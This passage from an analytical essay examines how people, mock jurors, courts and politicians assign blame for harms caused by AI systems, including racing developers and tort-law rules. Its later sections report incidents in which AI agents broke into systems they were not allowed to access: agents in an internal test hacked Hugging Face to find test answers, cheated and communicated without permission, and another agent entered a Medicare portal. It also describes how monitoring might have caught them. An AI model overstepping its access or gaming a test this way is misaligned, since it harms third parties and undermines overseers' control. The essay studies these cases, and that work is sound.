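The more replaceable a helper was, the less responsible people thought he was for the ship. The first replacement reduced his perceived responsibility the most, and each additional one reduced it less. In a later experiment, people also considered whether a replacement had time to spare, and held the helper more responsible if the replacement was busy.

Replaceability had a modest effect. The line that Wu and Gerstenberg fitted to the ratings starts at about 88 for a helper nobody could have replaced and falls to about 60 when extended to a helper somebody would certainly have replaced. Eighteen of the 50 participants were better described as ignoring replacements altogether. One wrote that a ship needs all three trades, so everyone deserves an equal share regardless of how many others were available.

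These ratings are for a good outcome. Wu and Gerstenberg predict that blame works the same way. In their example, a neighbour who forgets to water someone's plants seems less responsible for the plants' death if the other neighbours would have forgotten too. But they did not test this prediction, and people may be less willing to excuse someone when there are victims.

If blame did follow the same line, a developer would also have to show that its rival's system would have done the same damage. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the rival would have released a system soon afterwards, and a 25% chance that this system would have been as dangerous. The chance of a replacement disaster is then 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, and the developer's rating would fall from 88 to about 82. With three such independent rivals, the chance rises to 49% and the rating falls to about 74. Rival systems probably share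 some faults, so the extra rivals would probably help the developer less than this. The rival's release might also have come months later, giving somebody time to find the fault.

Some developers would argue instead that their rival would have done worse. Falk and colleagues cite the British politician Boris Johnson, who in 2016 opposed a motion to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia. He told members of parliament that other Western countries would quickly take Britain's place and would have fewer scruples. This is a stronger claim than the replacement excuse, because it makes the act look like a way of limiting harm. It is also harder to make after a disaster, when everyone knows what the supposedly careful company's system did and can only guess what the rival's would have done.

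### When the rival releases too

A developer whose rival also released a dangerous system does not have to speculate about what the rival would have done. If either release was enough to cause the disaster, neither company passes the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility still applies. It is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other changes needed to make a company's release decisive. Here N is 1, because the harm would have depended on the developer alone if the rival had not released. The developer's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/2, and so is the rival's.

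| What happened | Developer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer released, and the rival would not have | 1 | 0 |
| Both released, and either release was enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both released, and the harm needed both | 1 | 1 |
| Only the developer released, but the rival would have otherwise | 1 or 1/2 | 0 |

The last row is uncertain because it depends on what counts as a change, a difficulty that Lagnado and colleagues acknowledge. If we take it as fixed that the rival released nothing, the harm depended on the developer, whose degree of responsibility is 1. If keeping the rival from releasing its system counts as a change, the developer's degree is 1/2. The rival gets 0 in either case because it caused nothing. A developer can therefore share responsibility with another company only if that company actually released a dangerous system.

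When any one release is enough to cause the harm, each company's degree gets smaller as more companies release. With four companies, each has a degree of 1/4, just as each of the three marksmen in the London siege has 1/3. These degrees are not shares of a whole, even though they add up to 1 here. When the harm needs both of two releases, the two degrees add up to 2.

Lagnado and colleagues found that people don't seem to divide up a fixed amount of responsibility, and will hold several members of a group fully responsible for the same outcome. They cite the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, for whom "fully" responsible means responsible "with no diminution", not solely responsible. Courts don't shorten a sentence for murder just because there were several murderers. So two racing developers might each get a high rating, whereas someone who read 1/2 as a share would expect each to get half the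 usual blame.

People's ratings still depend on what the others did. In *Finding fault* (2012), Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado distinguish complements, whose efforts are all needed, from substitutes, any one of whom will do. They found that people gave more blame to a person who had failed when his complement had succeeded than when his substitute had. If a disaster can be avoided only when every company holds back, the companies are complements. A company that released while all its rivals waited would then get more blame than one that released along with everyone else, as the formula also predicts (1 versus 1/2).

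The formula leaves out how important someone seemed beforehand, which Lagnado and colleagues call criticality. Wu and Gerstenberg give the example of bystanders at an emergency. If nobody helps, any one of them could have changed the outcome, so the formula gives each a degree of 1, however many there are. Yet people feel less responsible when there are more bystanders. Lagnado and colleagues combine criticality with how close a person came to making a difference, and report that the combined model explains earlier results and those of a new experiment. On that view, people might hold the market leader more responsible than a small competitor for an identical release if they had been relying on the leader to set the standard.

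Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, point out that people sometimes hold individuals responsible whose contribution made no relevant difference to the outcome. This is a problem for theories that tie responsibility closely to what would otherwise have happened, and for a developer whose whole defence is that the disaster would have happened anyway.

### Promises, warnings and public statements

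Racing doesn't break a rule in itself, since companies normally try to be first. After a disaster, people would decide whether it was a violation partly by what else the developer had said and done. As with the neighbour who promised to water the plants, a public promise to finish certain tests would count against a developer that broke it. The promise would also weaken the excuse that nobody in the industry ran such tests.

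An ignored warning would also count against the developer, because it would show that the developer could have foreseen the harm. But it may add less blame than one would expect if the developer is already at fault for not looking for problems. In the bank studies, people blamed the developer with worrying test results about as much as the one that had tested too little.

AI developers have also said publicly that the pace is too fast, in the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" and in an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published that September. None of the experiments described here tests whether such a statement would increase or reduce blame after a disaster, and either is possible.

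A developer's public statements about risk could make it look worse because they are evidence of what it knew, which affects the degree of blame, or expected responsibility, that Halpern describes. Suppose a developer thinks its system has a 10% chance of a disastrous fault, and that its one rival is as likely as not to release a system that would do the same harm. The developer's responsibility for the harm is 1 if the rival doesn't release and 1/2 if it does, so its degree of blame is 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2), or 0.075, compared with 0.1 if it had no rival. If its public statements show that it actually put the risk at 20%, the figure doubles to 0.15. With these invented numbers, competition removes a quarter of the blame, and even a rival certain to release would remove only half. Admitting to a higher risk could easily add more blame than the rivalry removes.

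The same statement could help the developer if people think it is sincere and take it as evidence that no company could stop alone. A company that asked for common limits, and offered to accept them if its rivals did, could say that it had tried to change the situation and failed. People would probably find this more convincing if the company had also supported binding rules, or had delayed a release to its own disadvantage, than if it had only published a letter.

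The developer in the AI case could not have slowed the whole industry down, and few people would blame it for that, but it could have waited for its own staff to finish testing the system and find the fault. Public warnings might even weaken the excuse by helping to create a norm. If the leading companies all say that it is wrong to release systems faster than they can check them, any of them would find it harder to claim that nobody thought so at the time.

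## How would a jury divide the fault?

If the victims of an AI disaster sued the developer in the United States, the jurors would answer a series of questions on a verdict form rather than rate causes on a scale from 0 to 100. A judge would then turn their answers into sums of money. Some of the questions resemble those in the experiments, but the answer to one question can end the case before the jurors reach the next.

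### The questions on the form

In a negligence case, the person suing claims that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused a loss. The jurors decide whether the defendant was careless and whether the loss would have happened without that carelessness. They also decide whether the carelessness was a proximate cause, meaning one connected closely enough to the loss for the law to hold someone responsible. If several parties were at fault, the jurors assign each one a percentage of the fault.

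The law needs proximate cause because the but-for test counts too many things as causes. The system could not have hurt anyone if nobody had founded the company that built it, but no jury would hold the founders liable for founding it. Knobe and Shapiro (2021), in *Proximate Cause Explained*, quote a rule from the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, that limits liability to harms resulting from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Releasing a system before the end of its safety test is careless because the system may have a dangerous fault, and in the AI case such a fault caused the harm. A missed deadline for unrelated paperwork should not count under this rule, although unrelated violations often affect people's causal ratings in experiments.

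Jurors have usually decided that the defendant was careless before they consider causation. If they react as people did in the experiments, that finding would make them more willing to say that the defendant also caused the loss.

A superseding cause is a later act or event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Although causal superseding was a matter of degree in the experiments, courts treat it as all or nothing. If jurors decide that a hospital's misuse of an AI system superseded the developer's early release, the developer owes nothing for the patients' injuries.

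### When a later wrong replaces an earlier one

In 1924 a New York shopkeeper sold an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old boy, although the law forbade sales to anyone under sixteen. The boy's mother asked the shopkeeper to take it back. He refused, so she hid it. Six months later the boy found the rifle, and while he and a friend were taking turns shooting at a target, a shot blinded a seven-year-old in one eye. In *Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928), the court held the shopkeeper liable even though the mother had hidden the rifle badly. By contrast, the court in *Carter v. Towne* had excused the gunpowder sellers after the boy's family took charge of the powder.

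Knobe, who helped write the original pen story, and Shapiro, a law professor, think the psychology of causal judgment can explain why such cases have different outcomes. On their account, judges first consider how wrong each act was, then use that to decide which act was the cause, and only then decide who should pay. When a harm needs two causes, the later act supersedes the earlier one only if it violates norms more seriously. The mother was careless, but the shopkeeper had broken the law and refused to take the rifle back, so her carelessness did not supersede what he did.

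Knobe and Shapiro tested this against the cases in *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, a leading treatise. Its authors regarded proximate cause as a disguised judgment about responsibility, so they had no reason to pick cases that would suit the theory. In one case, a careless driver broke a person's hip and a doctor allegedly treated the fracture badly. The doctor's negligence did not supersede the driver's. In another, a railway employee had a hernia on his right side, allegedly because of the railway's negligence, and a surgeon who mistook him for another patient operated on the left. The court held that the surgeon's mistake superseded the railway's negligence.

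Prosser and Keeton say that ordinary medical mistakes are foreseeable and extraordinary ones are not, which explains these two cases just as well. Knobe and Shapiro think their own account does better when an injured person later dies by suicide while of sound mind. The suicide usually supersedes the original wrong as the cause of death if that wrong was mere negligence, but courts have held wrongdoers liable for the death after blackmail, rape or torture. But suicide is also easier to foresee after torture than after an ordinary accident, so foreseeability could still be part of the explanation.

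The theory also applies to cases where either of two causes was enough. If two people wrongly start fires that merge and burn down a field, the law usually treats both fires as proximate causes, although either fire alone would have burned the field. But in *Cook v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Saint Marie Railway Co.* (1898), a negligent railway escaped liability because its fire had joined one that started naturally. Knobe and Shapiro compare this to the finding that people favour the more normal cause when either is enough. A simpler explanation is that the owner would have lost the building even if nobody had done anything wrong, and the court saw no reason to leave him better off. Two developers that each carelessly released a system capable of doing all the damage would be more like the two people who wrongly started fires, so neither could escape liability by pointing to the other.

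Knobe and Shapiro knew how each case had ended when they judged who had behaved worse, which weakens this evidence. The decisions also come from judges, who may reason differently from jurors. Still, the general pattern agrees with experiments by Gill and colleagues, in which another person's misconduct lowered the causal rating of an offender much less than that of an innocent person. A hospital's ordinary carelessness would therefore do little to help a developer that had cut its test short. The developer would have a better chance if the hospital had deliberately switched off the monitoring.

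Knobe and Shapiro accept that judges sometimes set causation aside for policy reasons. New York courts once held that a person who carelessly started a fire had to pay only for the first building it destroyed, because they thought paying for a whole town was too great a burden for anyone. An AI catastrophe could raise the same problem, since the losses might exceed everything the developer owned. A court that limited liability for that reason would be deciding how much a company can be made to pay, regardless of what the jurors thought had caused the harm.

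### Should the law follow ordinary judgment?

Experiments can partly answer whether jurors' ordinary ideas about causation match the law's. *Causation, Contribution, and Legal Liability* (Solan and Darley, 2001) reports experiments on whether people think someone must have caused a harm, or enabled it, to be liable for it. *Must Torts Be Wrongs?* (Sanders, Kugler and colleagues) reports four studies of accidents between strangers, in which a substantial percentage of people, varying with the situation, held someone liable who had not been negligent. Some jurors might therefore want a developer that had finished every test to pay for a disaster anyway, although a judge would tell them that negligence requires a lack of care.

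In *Ordinary Causation*, Macleod (2019) surveyed nearly 1,500 people eligible for jury service about causal phrases in American statutes. The Supreme Court had interpreted such phrases as requiring but-for causation because that is their ordinary meaning, in the Court's view. Macleod concluded that the Court was wrong about how people use them, and that the mistake also raises concerns about recent criminal and tort cases.

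The argument for following ordinary usage is that people need to understand the law to obey it. In *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*, Güver and Kneer note that criminal law in particular is supposed to use words in their everyday sense, and that jurors without legal training help decide cases. But ordinary judgments may be influenced by things that should not matter in law, such as the irrelevant green cap in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*.

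*Some Doubts about Folk Jurisprudence* objects more generally that the legal system is artificial and highly technical, so the meaning of its concepts doesn't depend on how the whole population understands them. If that is right, surveys can't establish what "proximate cause" means. They can still help predict what jurors will do, because jurors don't stop thinking about causes in their usual way when they hear a legal definition.

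### Four small harms

The closest evidence on how jurors would treat an AI comes from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors. The participants first learned that a party is legally at fault only if its conduct lacked reasonable care, the harm depended on that conduct, and a harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each then judged two of four stories, in which a victim loses $100,000 and sues both the person who used an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it.

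In the first story, a fan makes fake recordings of an influencer crying that she has been kidnapped, and a scammer uses one to trick her husband. In the second, a man passes on an AI's diet plan to a friend and adds his own advice to fast. The friend ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor and damages his kidneys. In the third, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system. The system learns the novel and reproduces long excerpts for strangers, and the publisher cancels the book. In the fourth, a restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website, and the AI deletes a neighbour's business records from their shared server.

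The mock jurors in the experiment divided the fault three times. They first divided 100% of it among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. Finally, the mock jurors learned how their percentages would translate into money and divided the fault again.

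Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks for both of their stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Of all the individual judgments that passed the checks, 25% gave the AI some fault. That share was much higher for the stories about the novel (39.6%) and the deleted records (37.1%) than for those about the kidnapping (15.6%) and the diet (9.5%). The researchers wrote the kidnapping and diet stories so that the company did not contribute to the harm.

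The AI that deleted the records most resembles a misaligned system, because it pursued a harmless goal in a way nobody had asked for. One participant gave it 65% of the fault for deleting important data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35% and said it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to. Both had read the same story, but only the first treated the AI as acting independently of its maker.

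Nearly two-thirds of the mock jurors gave the AI no fault in either story, whereas the misaligned AI in Carro and Lagnado's bank robbery scenario got an average blame rating of 68.5 out of 100. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The mock jurors had just learned a legal definition of fault, their percentages had to add up to 100, and their stories did not involve an AI robbing a bank.

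People who thought the AI systems they used every day could plan, or could feel pain and pleasure, did not reliably assign more fault to the AI in the stories. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, both consistent with zero. This need not contradict Joo's experiments, which varied the description of the AI being judged, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about systems unrelated to the case.

### Where the AI's fault went

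Three of the mock jurors each assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked novel to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When they had to leave the AI out, no two of them divided the fault the same way.

| Mock juror | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
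| Lowered the company's share | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's fault shifts to the victim or the user instead of the company. For the juror in the middle row, the amount of leakage depends on the standard. It is 8 points if the company should answer for everything its AI did, and zero if removing the AI should leave the other parties' shares in the same proportion to one another.

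The researchers' estimate of how often blame leaked runs from 27% to 73%, depending on how the AI's share was expected to be reassigned. If the company was expected to absorb all of it, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault. It went only to the user in 31 of them, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. If the other parties' shares were expected to stay in the same proportions, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments. The other two couldn't be counted because they had given the AI all the fault, leaving no shares to compare.

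Each standard has some support in law. When a defendant can't pay, American courts and statutes commonly divide its share among the others in proportion to their fault. But when an employee is at fault, the employer is liable for the employee's whole share. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two shares together. The employer is the better comparison for an AI developer because the developer built the system and decided what it would be allowed to do, whereas the other defendants did not create the one that can't pay.

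Both percentages measure how often fault moved, not how much of it moved, so 73% does not mean that users and victims took on 73% of the AI's fault. Also, no group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the shifts may have happened because participants changed their minds when they reread the story.

The questions in the Path Model of Blame were good at predicting who would get more fault but poor at predicting how much. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more of a duty or ability to prevent it got at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. When a participant judged two parties to be alike in these respects, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time. In the AI case, jurors would probably give the developer more fault than a customer who followed the instructions, but these results don't show whether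 the developer's share would be 55% or 90%.

None of the four stories involves a company racing its competitors, and each harm was an accident that cost one family or business $100,000. The mock jurors all had at least a bachelor's degree, judged alone and heard no lawyers. The finding that 36% blamed an AI is therefore a poor guide to what jurors would do after a catastrophe that killed many people, when both sides had spent months preparing their evidence.

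### What the developer would owe

Suppose a jury would like to give 40% of the fault to the AI, 35% to its developer, 15% to the user and 10% to the victim, who lost $100,000. The judge tells the jurors to leave the AI out. If they keep the other shares in proportion, they divide each by the 60% that remains:

developer's share = 35 / (100 − 40) = 58.3%

If jurors give the AI's whole 40% share to the developer, the developer's share rises from 35% to 75%. They could also leave the developer at 35% and split the AI's 40 points between the user and the victim.

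How much the developer pays also depends on how the law treats multiple defendants. Under several liability, each defendant pays only for its own percentage of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any defendant at fault. Most versions of either rule first deduct the victim's own share.

| What happens to the AI's 40% | Developer | User | Victim | Developer owes, several liability | Developer can be made to pay, joint and several |
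|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided in proportion | 58.3% | 25% | 16.7% | $58,333 | $83,333 |
| All to the developer | 75% | 15% | 10% | $75,000 | $90,000 |
| Half to the user, half to the victim | 35% | 35% | 30% | $35,000 | $70,000 |

Under several liability, the jurors' division of fault changes what the developer owes by as much as $40,000. Joint and several liability halves that difference, because the developer can still be made to pay the user's share. A developer that paid more than its own share could try to recover the excess from the user, but if the user had no money, the developer would bear the loss rather than the victim.

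Some states make a defendant responsible for the whole award only if it bears most of the fault. With a threshold of 51%, the developer could have to pay $83,333 or $90,000 in the first two rows but only $35,000 in the last. The developer would owe nothing in any row under contributory negligence, an older rule that denies compensation to anyone even slightly at fault. That rule would matter less after a catastrophe, since most victims would probably never have used the system.

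Nguyen and colleagues argue for joint and several liability among those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. They point out that Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability for negligence but make an exception for spills of hazardous substances. Their proposal would not help a victim who had taken on the AI's share of the fault, as happened in 23 of the 97 judgments. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further by treating AI systems as products, not requiring victims to prove carelessness, and making companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. It applies to products released from 9 December 2026.

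### Telling jurors what their percentages will do

A juror who knows that a victim with 50% of the fault gets nothing might settle on 49%. Leibman, Bennett and Fetter write in *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold from Civil Juries* that one of the most contentious issues in American procedural law is how much to tell civil juries about the consequences of their findings.

In the last phase of the mock-juror experiment, about two-thirds of participants learned a rule under which a difference of one percentage point in fault could leave the victim with nothing or make one defendant pay for everything. The rest learned only rules under which payments rise and fall gradually with fault. A calculator on the screen showed everyone what each party would owe.

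People rarely moved their answers across a threshold. They did so in 10 of 258 judgments after learning a rule with a threshold, and in 3 of 131 without learning one. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together, they made final answers 3.9 percentage points more likely to fall on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

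The few participants who did cross a threshold never mentioned the money. One raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51% after assuming that the company had given the user reason to think the manuscript would be safe, which the story does not say. Another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. These numbers are unlikely to be accidents, but most participants may have been reluctant to make similar changes, because they had just explained their earlier percentages and the researchers reminded them of those percentages. Real jurors who learn the rule before they start have no earlier percentages to stick to.

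Real verdicts suggest that the consequences may matter more. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to give a victim more than half the fault in states where doing so would bar compensation. The study compared different cases in different states, so it can't prove that the rule caused the difference. Jurors may have read the evidence differently, or lawyers may have brought different cases to trial.

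Judges keep other things from jurors too. A defendant's wealth is generally irrelevant to whether it was at fault, and federal judges can exclude evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. The developer's lawyers could use the same rule to keep out a missed paperwork deadline or an executive's offensive messages. This would partly protect the developer from the reaction people had to the man without the green cap. But a judge couldn't make jurors forget what they already knew about a famous company, and few would need evidence to know that a leading AI developer was rich.

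### One-third for Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was badly hurt. Tesla argued that the driver was entirely at fault, but a federal jury in Miami found the company 33% to blame (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)*, 2025).

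The investment site Fintool gives the driver's share as the remaining 67%. The result is in the same direction as the experiments in which people blamed a human more than an automated car when both had made mistakes. But one verdict can't confirm those findings, because this driver had taken his eyes off the road to look for a phone, and a jury might have blamed a driver less for only reacting too slowly.

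Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. If the $42.6 million in compensation is only Tesla's 33% share, the jurors valued the whole loss at about $129 million. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes, and juries don't generally divide them according to fault. A developer could therefore persuade a jury that somebody else was mostly to blame and still owe a very large sum.

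The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The victims' side replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the collision, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

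This resembles a claim that the driver's conduct was a superseding cause. The word "recklessness" matters because, in the cases Knobe and Shapiro examined, ordinary negligence rarely relieved an earlier wrongdoer of liability, but much worse conduct often did. The victims' answer makes the driver's mistake look like something Tesla encouraged. An AI developer could expect the same dispute about any customer who trusted its system too much.

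### Jurors and corporations

The jurors Valerie Hans studied in *Business on Trial* (2000) expected a higher standard of conduct from corporations than from individuals, and they were also more suspicious of the injured people who sued. Companies often complain that jurors make them pay because they can afford to, but Nguyen and colleagues report that Hans found no support for this idea in its simple form.

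A higher standard for companies would make it easier for jurors to decide that the developer had been careless in cutting its test short. Suspicion of the person suing might lead them to assign more of the fault to someone who had been using the system when it went wrong. It would probably matter less for a bystander like Benavides, who had made no choices about the technology that killed her. But Hans's jurors judged companies long before anyone could sue over an AI agent, and people may now hold AI companies to a higher or lower standard than those jurors applied.

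A racing developer would probably tell the jury that it had tested its system as thoroughly as anyone else in the industry. Business groups supporting Tesla's appeal have made a similar point. In a brief summarised on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), they urge the court not to impose a duty to adopt features that are not standard in cars. If jurors hold companies to a higher standard than individuals, they may not accept common practice as good enough, particularly when the developer's own staff had asked for more time.

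The race itself would probably matter most when the jurors considered punitive damages. An executive's email ordering the release to beat a rival would add little to the evidence that the test was unfinished. But it would show that the company knowingly risked other people's safety for its own advantage, and jurors could punish it for that even after settling the percentages of fault.

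## Whom do the public and policymakers blame after real incidents?

No jury has yet had to divide the fault for an AI catastrophe, but in 2026 several AI systems broke into computers that their developers had not meant them to access. These incidents did much less damage than the disaster in the AI case. They were real, though, and most of the people who explained them had something to gain from how blame was assigned.

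### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that lets developers store and share code. They were apparently looking for answers to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the attack partly to the misalignment of the company's models. The agents had cheated, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. The company also blamed itself. It had run the test without the safeguards it uses for its customers. Some staff had noticed agents misbehaving in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how much that mattered.

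OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, a claim one would expect a developer to dispute. If the estimate is right and the team would have acted on the alert, the harm needed both the agents' misbehaviour and the lack of that monitoring, much as in the AI case.

OpenAI may have had reasons to blame missing safeguards. A company can add safeguards faster than it can correct its models' goals, so this explanation is reassuring about the future. OpenAI also called the attack a warning "for us and for the world" and predicted that other models would soon be as capable, which makes the attack look like a problem for the whole industry. It did not name competition as a cause.

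Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. Reviewers can learn a lot from one week of activity about what the agents did, but much less about why nobody had stopped them earlier. Even if the reviewers are honest, such an analysis is likely to make the agents' behaviour look like the main cause.

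News outlets also selected different causes. In July, the Associated Press published *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026). In September, the conservative site Townhall published *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (Bolt, 2026). OpenAI's account supports both descriptions, but someone who saw only one headline might infer that only the models, or only the people, had done anything wrong.

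Whether the agents knew they were breaking a rule is also debatable. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But OpenAI published parts of the agents' reasoning, in which one described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". In the experiments, people who broke a norm unknowingly were seen as less of a cause. If the same applies to AIs, people who read that excerpt would see the agents as more of a cause than people who read the employee's remark would.

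### What politicians blamed

In August, 29 House Democrats signed a letter to OpenAI (Representative Casar's office, 2026). They raised the possibility that a rogue AI had hacked other firms "in defiance of human commands", but they asked about "potential negligence" by OpenAI and wanted Congress to investigate the company's "culpability". They treated the AI as a possible cause of the attack but directed the blame at its developer. After OpenAI replied, Casar's office published a second letter, in which Casar criticised security errors by OpenAI and flaws in the third-party software it relied on.

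Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face incident. He said it was "reckless" of the company to continue testing after it had detected rogue behaviour (Reuters, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). He also accused OpenAI of giving the outside reviewers too little information (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). The charge of recklessness depends on OpenAI having known about the risk.

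Hawley chaired a hearing on the attack on 30 September, where he said that "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He also compared AI developers to companies that make faulty products (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A manufacturer can't excuse itself by blaming its product, so on this comparison the AI's misbehaviour counts against the developer. Hawley was not just following a party line, since his position differs from that of the White House and much of his own party, but a senator who leads an investigation has an interest in finding a culprit.

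The law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that criminal laws traditionally require proof of human intent, which is difficult to get when an autonomous system commits the act. He urged them to consider strict liability if an AI agent injures or kills someone or damages critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company has to pay even if nobody can prove that it was careless, so a developer would gain little by showing that it had tested its system as thoroughly as its rivals.

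OpenAI accepted that its safeguards had failed but denied that it had broken the law. The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company under California's computer-access law, asking for a court order against further intrusions rather than for money. OpenAI said the case was "completely without merit".

Other critics looked beyond the company. In *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants Congress to pass binding federal rules, blamed the lack of such rules for leaving people in danger. Its argument treats the government's inaction as a cause, which persuades only people who already think the government had a duty to act.

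### Where competition came in

Hardly anyone named competition as a cause of the attack itself. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) mentioned the companies' commercial incentive to move quickly, but mainly blamed OpenAI's decisions about how to build and test its models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Associated Press, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026). He had inside knowledge of both companies, but he was criticising the industry in general.

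Senator Richard Blumenthal came closer to blaming the pursuit of profit. In a letter published in September (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI appeared to be putting performance and profit ahead of public safety. However, he was referring to its release, after the attack, of a new model that the company had described as harder to monitor. He also used the letter to promote his bill, which would require independent audits.

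At the hearing, senators discussed competition mostly as a reason not to slow down. Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that the United States would fall behind if it restricted AI development and China did not. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China wouldn't pause even if the United States did. Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let AI agents operate unchecked. So politicians were already making the argument that a developer might use to excuse a rushed release, but they were making it on behalf of the country.

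The attack is weak evidence about how people would judge racing, though. It happened during an internal test, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so nobody could point to a launch date that the company had brought forward to beat a rival. If an investigation found an email in which the company ordered staff to skip the safeguards because a competitor was catching up, people would probably mention competition much more in their explanations.

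### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and that OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend. Albanese's description makes the agent sound like a disobedient person, but he directed his complaints at OpenAI.

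Much of the anger was about what OpenAI did afterwards. It learned of the breach in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised, described the breaches as accidental and admitted the company's response was "not good enough". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) presents his appearance as an attempt to repair relations with Australia.

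The late email can't have caused a breach that had already happened, but it is a separate wrong for which people can reasonably blame OpenAI. Like the missing green cap, the delay may also have affected how people explained the harm, though no published survey of Australians tested this.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also suggested Australian organisations put more effort into protecting their websites. The advice may have been sensible, since the portal was an old system and a minister had already asked for its data to be moved, but it also made the victim part of the explanation for what happened.

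The Australian government wanted American AI companies to invest in the country, so it had a reason to keep the dispute under control. It had also been slow to react. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that the prime minister's office heard about OpenAI's email nine days after it was sent. Ministers could draw attention away from the government's delay by emphasising the company's.

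A government review later made 18 recommendations, and in November the government said it had accepted them all. One was to consider reforming the criminal law, and the review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the offence would apply when an AI model behaves harmfully and the company that developed it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

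Prosecutors would have to prove both parts of the proposed offence. One is that the AI behaved harmfully, so its misbehaviour would form part of the case against the developer. The other resembles the questions about duty and capacity in Malle and colleagues' account of blame. A developer could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable steps, but not merely by showing that the AI had acted on its own.

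### A test with the wrong settings

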